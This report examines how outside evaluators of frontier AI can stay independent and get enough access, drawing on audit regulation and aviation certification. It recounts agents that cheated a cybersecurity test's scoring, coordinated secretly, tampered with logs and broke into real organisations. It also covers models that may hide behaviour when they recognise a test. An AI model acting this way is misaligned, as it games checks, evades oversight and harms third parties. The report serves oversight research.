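| Type of audit firm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Six US firms in global networks (includes the Big Four) | 26% | 13% |
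| Other US firms, inspected yearly | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms, inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

Inspectors look for audits that are likely to have problems, so these rates do not describe audits in general. A fault in an audit also does not mean that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, points out that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. Still, an auditor who skips the work gives investors no protection, even if the audit opinion happens to be right.

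The sudden improvement has attracted suspicion. Thomson Reuters reports that the Big Four's rate had risen from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, writes in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the recent trend would have predicted 14% to 17% for 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year. Using an AI model, he calculated the odds of a fall that large happening by chance at 1 in 6,000.

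Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings. The previous year's Big Four reports all carried the same date, but this year's were dated over a span of nine weeks, with Ernst & Young's last. The PCAOB's new chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at Ernst & Young, and neither body has said whether they recused themselves. Kramer admits that this is speculation, and his odds rule out only luck as an explanation for the improved results. Inspectors may have chosen easier audits, or the firms may have improved. Favouritism towards the Big Four also would not explain why smaller US firms' results improved so much, though more lenient inspections of all firms would.

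Better evidence that inspection works comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. Some countries refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, so Phillip Lamoreaux was able to compare auditors who faced inspection with auditors who did not in a 2016 paper. He found that those who faced it gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. He found no such differences before inspections began. The countries that refused may have differed in other ways, but the prospect of inspection seems to have made auditors stricter.

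Inspectors have conflicts of interest too. In 2015 a PCAOB employee moved to KPMG and brought confidential lists of the audits that his former colleagues planned to inspect. KPMG obtained more lists over the next two years and reviewed its files for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 it agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and cheating on internal exams.

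The PCAOB has become weaker. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members and cut its budget, which will be $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026), down from about $400 million for 2025. The PCAOB and the SEC together brought 39 cases against auditors in 2025, down from 58 in 2024 (The Brattle Group, *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover*, 2026). The PCAOB brought 84% of its 2025 cases before its chair resigned in July.

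In August 2026 the PCAOB planned to close its office for investors' concerns (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it created five enforcement units, one of them named "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). Despite that unit's name, the PCAOB has no authority over the firms that test AI models. A new administration changed the PCAOB quickly, and the same could happen to a similar body for AI. Fixed terms would help only if the government could not dismiss members early, and a compulsory fee would protect the body less if a political appointee set its budget.

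### Applying the rules to AI evaluators

The most detailed attempt to adapt these rules to AI comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and AI companies, a public register of auditors' financial ties, and a strict boundary between auditing and consulting. It acknowledges that the full rules could leave too few qualified people.

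Someone who has recently left a developer could, for example, do a narrow technical task on an audit but not lead it. That seems a sensible compromise as long as the task doesn't cover the person's own work. In AI, it would make more sense to base a ban on which system someone worked on than on a fixed number of years. An engineer who built a developer's misuse monitoring in 2025 should not assess it in 2027 if the developer is still using it.

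Moves from evaluator to developer are harder to control than moves the other way. OpenAI, for example, could offer a job to any of the Apollo assessors working there. Sarbanes-Oxley allows such moves, but if the person takes one of the top posts, it temporarily bars the audit firm from auditing that company. In a field with a handful of evaluators, that rule would let a developer get rid of a strict one by hiring its lead assessor. A better rule would require assessors to report any job talks at once and leave the project, and require a colleague to recheck their recent work.

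SEC rules bar everyone on an audit team from owning shares in the client. Brundage and colleagues would apply this only to lead auditors and let others keep their shares if they disclose them. Many experts hold shares in private AI companies and cannot easily sell them, but disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest. If a junior assessor had $2 million in a developer's shares and an honest but unfavorable report lowered their price by 5%, the assessor would lose $100,000. Experts who own shares could answer the team's technical questions without grading the results. Owning an index fund that includes Google's parent company is a much smaller problem, because one company's setback barely affects the fund.

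Helping to design safeguards conflicts most directly with the SEC's principles. Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers would be difficult to combine with an independent audit of the same systems. Yet an evaluator who finds a weakness but won't explain it would be of little use. Brundage and colleagues point to penetration testers, who are paid to break into a company's systems and then help the company fix what they find. An evaluator could reasonably describe a fault and say what a repair must achieve, while someone else designs the repair. If the evaluator does suggest the design, a different organisation should test it.

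Evaluators will find it hard to avoid relying on a single client in such a small field. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of their firm's fees. An evaluator paid equally by six frontier developers, with no other income, would get about 17% from each. To bring each share down to 10%, it would need to earn 40% of its income elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit.

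Even a strict limit on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client can leave individual staff dependent on that client. Andersen earned more than $9 billion worldwide in 2001, and Enron supplied less than 1% of it. But Enron was the main client of David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, and losing it would have hurt his career far more than it would have hurt the firm. An evaluator should also make sure that nobody's pay or promotion depends on keeping one developer happy.

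AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, already requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and prohibits pay that depends on the evaluation's result.

### AVERI's four levels of assurance

How much trust an honest audit report deserves depends on how much the auditor checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much checking is behind a report. The costs are their own rough estimates.

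| Level | Length | What the audit could detect | Independence rules | Cost | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Disclose conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Cooling-off periods, several sources of income, published terms | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
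| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Payment from someone other than the developer | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. Brundage and colleagues say one of the first audits at this level was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They want AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-4 borrows from methods used to verify arms treaties and could one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

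The scale would make it harder to present a three-week test as proof that a company is safe. But the accord's third layer requires no particular level, so one signatory could buy an AAL-1 audit and another an AAL-2 audit, and both could truthfully say that an external auditor had assessed them.

The independence rules get stricter at higher levels, which is partly the wrong way round. An AAL-1 auditor has the least evidence and must rely most on judgement, so readers have more need to know that the judgement is unbiased. The lighter rules make sense given the shortage of auditors, but these cheaper audits are also likely to be the most common. At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years and may grow close to the developer's staff. Changing the people in charge of the audit every few years would reduce that risk.

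Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit, modelled on the PCAOB, to check the auditors. It would write standards, accredit auditors, examine their work and withdraw accreditation from those who do poor work. The government would give final approval to the standards. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce. These evaluators would gain work if auditing grew, but they would also face inspection.

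### Who should be allowed to audit AI?

Avani Desai, who runs the commercial audit firm Schellman, wants qualification rules too. Her firm assesses companies' cybersecurity and sells AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she argues that the accord's signatories should set minimum qualifications for assessors and require them to disclose conflicts of interest and submit their work to independent quality review.

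Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, argues similarly in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less. Evidence from Gujarat supports his argument, since plants there paid well below the cost of a proper audit.

Schellman and A-LIGN would both profit from such rules. A-LIGN (2026) calls itself the largest issuer of SOC 2 reports, in which accountants describe how a company protects its customers' data. If regulators based the qualifications on existing accreditations, both firms would start with an advantage, while a research nonprofit that is better at testing models might fail to qualify. Desai partly answers this objection by saying that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system. A separate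 licence for each kind of task would fit that view better than a single licence.

Attempts to make AI auditing a profession began before the accord. In December 2023, Rumman Chowdhury and others founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors to write a code of conduct, train auditors and eventually certify them, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023). One of its main principles was that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they audit.

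Semafor also reports that in an early audit of Anthropic's models, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center told the company little about its methods in order to stay impartial. After seeing the results, Anthropic concluded that sharing more information beforehand would have helped the testers find worrying behaviour. Independence rules should therefore keep the company from influencing the auditor's verdict but let the two sides discuss how the system works.

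### When the evaluator makes the mistake

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The earliest incident was in April. The tests should have kept the models away from real systems, and the failure was blamed on an outside testing firm's misconfiguration.

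No rule on shares or job offers would have prevented this, because an evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still set up a test badly. Less visible errors could be just as serious. If a fault in the test software makes a model fail tasks it could have completed, the evaluator may honestly report that a dangerous model is safe.

It can also be hard to establish afterwards who was responsible. A developer has a reason to blame its contractor, and the contractor may not want to argue if it hopes for more work. An inspector with access to both sides' records could work out who was at fault. Before high-risk tests, the same inspector could check that the test environment is properly isolated and that somebody is watching who can stop the test quickly. After the tests, it could check whether the logs from a sample of evaluations support the published conclusions.

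An inspectorate need not be expensive. Suppose six developers each released four major models a year, and each model had five outside evaluations. Re-examining a fifth of those 120 evaluations would mean 24 inspections a year. The PCAOB's 2025 budget came to roughly $500,000 for each audit it inspected, and at that rate 24 inspections would cost about $12 million. Finding inspectors would be harder, because they would need the same skills as the evaluators, and both evaluators and developers would want to hire them. After the KPMG affair, the inspectorate would be wise to impose a cooling-off period on its own staff from the start.

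## What must an outside evaluator be able to see, ask and publish?

An evaluator with no ties to a developer can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer shows it too little. The White House accord does not specify how much access external auditors get, so each company can decide. The access an auditor needs depends on what it has to find out.

### Four levels of access

The lowest level of access, called black-box access, lets evaluators send requests to the released model and read its answers, as any customer can. This works well for proving that a fault exists, because a single transcript can be enough, but much less well for proving that there is no fault. If an evaluator makes 3,000 requests, drawn at random from the ways people use the model, and gets no harmful answers, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. Over ten million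 conversations, that could still mean 10,000 harmful answers. The estimate also doesn't cover attackers, because they do not choose their requests at random.

A developer can also let evaluators test a model without its safeguards, by switching off the filters and supplying a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. These tests show how much depends on the safeguards. A broken filter does little harm if the model can't help a novice make a weapon anyway, but if it can, someone has to test the filters thoroughly. Evaluators can do this work before release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved before it is finished.

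Both kinds of test assume that a model behaves the same way under test as it does elsewhere. Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that this assumption is becoming unsafe, because a model that can deceive and can recognise a test could appear harmless until people start using it. Apollo wants evaluators to have white-box access, meaning access to the model's inner workings, including its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does). An evaluator with the weights can look for the internal activity that accompanies recognising a test, suppress it, and see whether the model then behaves worse. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) had already argued for this kind of access, on the ground that evaluators should understand why a model behaves as it does.

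Checkpoints and training data also let an evaluator examine the model's history, including whether training rewarded it for cheating or whether the training data contained the test questions. Apollo Research wrote in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, because the problems arose much earlier in development.

At the deepest level, evaluators read internal records and interview staff. They need this access to judge the company as well as the model.

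| What the evaluator can do | A claim this can support | A claim this can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Query the released model | The model gives dangerous advice when users ask in a certain way | The model never gives dangerous advice |
| Test the model without safeguards | The bare model could help an attacker, so the safeguards matter | The model behaves equally well when it doesn't recognise a test |
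| Inspect weights, checkpoints and training data | Training rewarded the model for cheating | Staff noticed the cheating and dealt with it |
| Read internal records and interview staff | The company investigated last month's alerts | Nobody kept any records from the evaluator |

The accord's third layer covers whether a company's controls work, and an auditor needs the deepest level of access to determine that. A company could offer less and still call the result an external assessment. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that every evaluation report state which claim the test was designed to support, which is a useful safeguard against this.

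Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. A thief with the weights could run the model without any safeguards, and a competitor would learn a great deal from the training data. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have secrets to protect too. If an evaluator sends private test questions to a developer's servers, the developer could train its next model on them. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss technical protections for evaluators who work remotely. But according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Carly Tryens, writing for the audit institute AVERI, complains that audit rules demand security and privacy with little guidance on how to achieve them.

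Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by working on the developer's premises and machines, so that the model weights stay on site. The developer then controls the evaluators' schedule and their access to the site and its computers.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows both what inside access can achieve and how a developer can limit that access. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It then let three outsiders examine its internal records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

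OpenAI had put about 1,200 agents in isolated computing environments to take a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes the investigators' finding that the agents had been communicating through an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days coordinating attempts to make the scoring software accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. No customer could have discovered any of this by questioning the released model, because the evidence was in the agents' messages and records.

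Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. If all three had worked eight hours a day, they would have had about seven minutes for each agent. With so little time, they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they warned had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

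Wijk found the AI analysis "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators had used models similar to the ones involved in the attack, which comes close to self-review. More days on site would not have solved this problem unless the investigators could read more of the material themselves.

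OpenAI also set the period under investigation. Greenblatt gives it as 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists dates in scope from 26 June. Neither range covers the whole episode, because the agents had been breaking into systems for about two months. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's technical report covered the full two months, but in less depth. Outsiders therefore have a detailed independent account of the end of the incident but must rely mainly on OpenAI for the beginning.

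The investigators stated at the top of their report that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This practice is simple and valuable because readers can learn whether the people who saw the redacted material thought it mattered.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for the "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted "NTSB-level access", referring to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal agency that investigates air crashes. The NTSB can compel a company to hand over records and decides how far back to look. The investigators OpenAI invited could ask for more access but could not compel the company to provide it. But OpenAI did not have to invite anyone,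 and without its cooperation the public would have known far less.

METR had already proposed a more regular process in July. According to The Decoder, it wants AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. To establish what drove the misbehaviour and how training had produced it, the investigators would need to run the models involved and analyse their training data, not just read the agents' messages.

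### The pledges of September 2026

Anthropic pledged to bring in independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz. On 12 September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow its rival in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman as promising evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

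Employee-level access needs a definition, because employees of the same company have very different access. A recruiter at a frontier developer can't open the training code, and a safety researcher may not see the plans for next year's products. METR proposed a sensible definition in October, writing that an evaluator should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". According to Mother Jones, METR's examples included training code and the company's simulation tools. Under this definition, an evaluator who assesses monitoring would see what the monitoring team sees, but would not be entitled to the company's sales forecasts.

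Apollo Research published its own principles at the end of September. According to its blog, it asked for employee-level access and asked that each assessment address a stated claim and end in a public report.

Anthropic's main step that month was agreeing to let staff from Accenture's Faculty work inside the company. On 5 November METR also published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR reports that the findings alarmed some people in the field and led to calls for new regulation.

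METR had disagreed with Anthropic on this subject before the pledges. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the automation of AI research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, question framing and other problems.

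METR based its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mainly on a draft of an internal review that Anthropic gave it and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on evidence the public could not see. Much of Anthropic's evidence was private, so outsiders could not have made the same criticisms with confidence. It is to Anthropic's credit that METR could publish such an unfavourable verdict after receiving private evidence from the company.

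Embedded work at Anthropic also began before September. In March, according to its list of research, METR published the results of an exercise in which it attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a wider pilot in which four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it answers). The developers also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally, and they decided which private information METR could disclose. METR assessed each company as a whole and intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. Periodic assessment suits the risk better than testing before each release, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working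 inside OpenAI's own test environment.

### What OpenAI's four assessors will examine

ITPro reports that OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November and promised them "deep access" to some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the responsible staff. Each group's access depends on its task.

| Assessor | Task | What OpenAI provides |
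|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems, chosen staff |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models during training, find the causes of bad behaviour and help to correct it | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
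| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; separately, test monitoring | Checkpoints, records of the agents' work and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of a model's alignment after its main training | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, so it is a likely place for a model to learn to cheat. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments on the run, according to OpenAI's announcement as quoted by Mowshowitz. But the run is fixed for this phase, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The agreement for METR's second assessment, of monitoring, is preliminary.

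Apollo will examine four claims, and each needs different evidence. Apollo needs the training data and the records of any changes OpenAI made during training to check whether training rewarded models for subversion, meaning covert work against their developer. It can run strong evaluations itself to test the claim that they do not provoke subversion. It needs the logs of internal use to check the claim that no model has attempted subversion there. It has to study both the monitors and the models' chains of thought to check whether the monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

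This is a much better specification than the accord's. Readers can see in advance what Apollo is trying to establish, and no one could check three of the four claims from outside. Its weakness is that OpenAI says it will provide "selected" models and checkpoints. The claim about internal use covers everything the models did, but if OpenAI chooses the sample, a clean result is good evidence only about that sample.

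Letting Apollo choose which checkpoints to examine would help, because OpenAI would not know beforehand which ones Apollo would open and so could not safely hide one it knew to be bad. A small sample would still miss a great deal. If two out of 100 checkpoints had a serious fault, an assessor who picked ten at random would include at least one faulty checkpoint only about 19% of the time.

Giving outside groups access could be worth the trouble because they can specialise in detecting covert misbehaviour. This work takes different skills from building models, and being good at it gives a developer little advantage in the market. Apollo Research argues that an outside group could therefore pool the expertise and use it at several developers, but only if assessments of training runs become normal practice rather than a one-off arrangement with a cooperative company.

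### Apollo's terms, clause by clause

Apollo has published more about its contract terms than most evaluators have, and those terms show how much a contract can shape a report. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Each ground is reasonable, but together they could cover almost anything a developer wants to withhold, since most of what matters about a frontier model is somebody's intellectual property. The clause would be stricter if OpenAI had to record each refusal in writing, so that Apollo could list the refusals in its report.

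OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may talk to. If someone who isn't on the approved list approaches an assessor, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. That may work for an assessor who already knows whom to ask, but an employee off the list who wants to warn Apollo about something will have to do it with the company's knowledge.

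Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that nobody looked at a certain alert for a week. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, or look for the delay in the monitoring records if it has access to them. If OpenAI declines and Apollo can't see the records, Apollo can't publish the engineer's account, but it can publish that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions.

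This rule gives OpenAI a veto over the facts that only its employees know. There is a good argument for the rule, because employees misremember, pass on rumours and sometimes have grudges, and a careful assessor would want to check a story like that anyway. The right to report a refusal only partly remedies the veto. Readers would learn that something was missing, but not whether it was an ignored alert or a harmless trade secret. The more often OpenAI refused for harmless reasons, the less readers could infer from any one refusal.

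A formal statement to an assessor that staff had ignored an alert could become evidence in a lawsuit, so OpenAI also has a strong legal reason to decline to make one. California sued the company in the week of the announcement over 80 incidents that the attorney general said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

The terms on redaction are stronger. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge those conclusions. It will publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Both will cover methods and limitations and list the questions Apollo could not assess.

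Confidential and unfavourable information will often overlap. A detailed account of how a model evaded a monitor would embarrass OpenAI and also help an attacker. Apollo and OpenAI could disagree in good faith about how much of it to publish. A referee accepted by both sides and allowed to read the disputed passage would settle such cases better than a public argument.

Under American standards, a financial auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit. This means stating that it can't say whether the accounts are right. A disclaimer is very damaging to a public company, so clients rarely refuse the auditor anything important. An AI assessor could do the same for each claim it evaluates. If OpenAI withheld half of the internal logs, for example, Apollo would give no opinion on whether models had attempted subversion during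 internal use, instead of reporting that it had found no attempts in the half it saw. For now, a disclaimer would hurt an AI developer much less than a public company, because no investor or regulator requires the developer to get a clean opinion.

OpenAI's right to screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest does little to protect readers, because OpenAI has no reason to object to an assessor who is too friendly to it. Readers need to see the assessors' ties for themselves.

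### How far this is from employee-level access

Many AI safety researchers immediately said that the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors had access to Slack, the messaging system OpenAI staff use to discuss their work. She compared their position to that of an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

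Her point about Slack is important because an assessor with a list of approved documents can answer only the questions it arrived with. On Slack, it could also learn about problem​s it hadn't thought of by reading employees' complaints, much as employees themselves do. Von Arx made the same point about interviews, saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". But Slack also contains personal conversations, legal advice and plans for unrelated products, so a company could reasonably refuse to open all of it. It could instead open the channels of the teams under assessment, which would be roughly what an employee on those teams sees.

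Mother Jones, which disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor and had the final say over much of what they would investigate. Different terms are not suspicious in themselves, since Goodfire needs access to a model's internals and Transluce mainly needs OpenAI's tests. But they make the programme hard to summarise, and a reader who heard that four independent groups had examined OpenAI could easily assume that each had seen everything.

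OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for the safety claims in question. These points are a fair defence of the programme as a first attempt, but they do little to defend the September promise, which Altman made without any such qualification.

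Mowshowitz welcomed the programme as voluntary work with credible partners, but wrote that it did not meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI had linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning the pledge. The accord sets a much lower standard, and if OpenAI now measures itself against that, the access it has already granted is enough. The fuller assessment that Transluce hopes to carry out in early 2027 should show whether OpenAI will go beyond the November terms.

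### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

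Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak thought he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

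OpenAI gives a different account, saying an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers, and that it remained committed to bringing in evaluators.

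Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not said publicly what the three did, possibly for legal reasons, and the three have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal. They may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because they were critics. One of Korbak's fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but METR was on the list of assessors six weeks later. In November he called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

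The dismissals can make outside evaluation harder even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Remaining staff know that a colleague whose job was to talk to METR was dismissed, and that he says OpenAI gave the way he communicated with METR as the reason. They don't know what he did wrong, if anything. A cautious employee will answer an assessor's questions as briefly as possible and volunteer nothing, without being told to. The assessor may well conclude that there is little to find.

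Limiting what assessors can learn from staff would damage an embedded assessment more than almost any restriction on documents. Records can show that a monitor raised an alert, but it may take an employee to explain that the team had stopped reading those alerts. Even the people who design monitoring for AI agents don't fully understand its gaps, so an assessor can't work out what to ask just by reading the manuals.

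American law protects financial auditors from some of this. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the SEC's rules under it forbid a company's directors and officers, and anyone acting under their direction, to coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor. The prohibition applies to audits of the company's accounts, and there is no equivalent for an AI company's dealings with safety assessors. Whistleblower statutes may protect some employees who report a danger or a breach of the law, but assessors mostly need ordinary conversations with employees about how things work, which fall well short of a formal complaint.

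A developer could better protect staff by contract without waiting for Congress. It could give them a written list of what they must not share with an assessor, such as passwords, weights and customers' data, and let them discuss anything else related to the assessment. Assessors bound by confidentiality could speak with staff in private, without informing management, and check what they learned before publishing it. Before the company disciplined anyone for talking to an assessor, a person outside management would have to confirm that the employee had shared something on the list. OpenAI could still punish a real leak, and an employee in Korbak's position would know in advance what he was allowed to say.

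## What does aviation show about inspectors employed by the manufacturer?

An outside assessor depends on what a developer agrees to show it, whereas the company's own staff can see almost everything. This access is the main attraction of the internal checking team that the White House accord requires. In aviation, the US government goes further and lets a manufacturer's engineers decide on its behalf whether the company's aircraft meet the safety rules. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, showed how this can fail.

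### Who picks the inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new US aircraft design before airlines can use it. It has too few staff to examine every system on a modern airliner, so Congress lets it delegate the work to qualified people, including manufacturers' employees. The FAA has done this for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do it too, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

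The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, many of whom worked for manufacturers, and gave each a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises companies instead of individuals. Experienced companies could then appoint and manage the engineers themselves. Boeing had about 1,500 of them. Company advisers handled much of their contact with the FAA, so the agency received fewer enquiries but also heard less. One engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that engineers under the old one knew they would lose their "livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would, and he thought that check had gone.

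The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, or about one for every 60 of Boeing's delegated engineers. In 2013 the office delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### What the software did

The MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor on the fuselage showed the nose pointing too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

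In the first design, MCAS also needed a high g-force reading before it acted, and it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it needed no g-force reading and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. It could also activate repeatedly.

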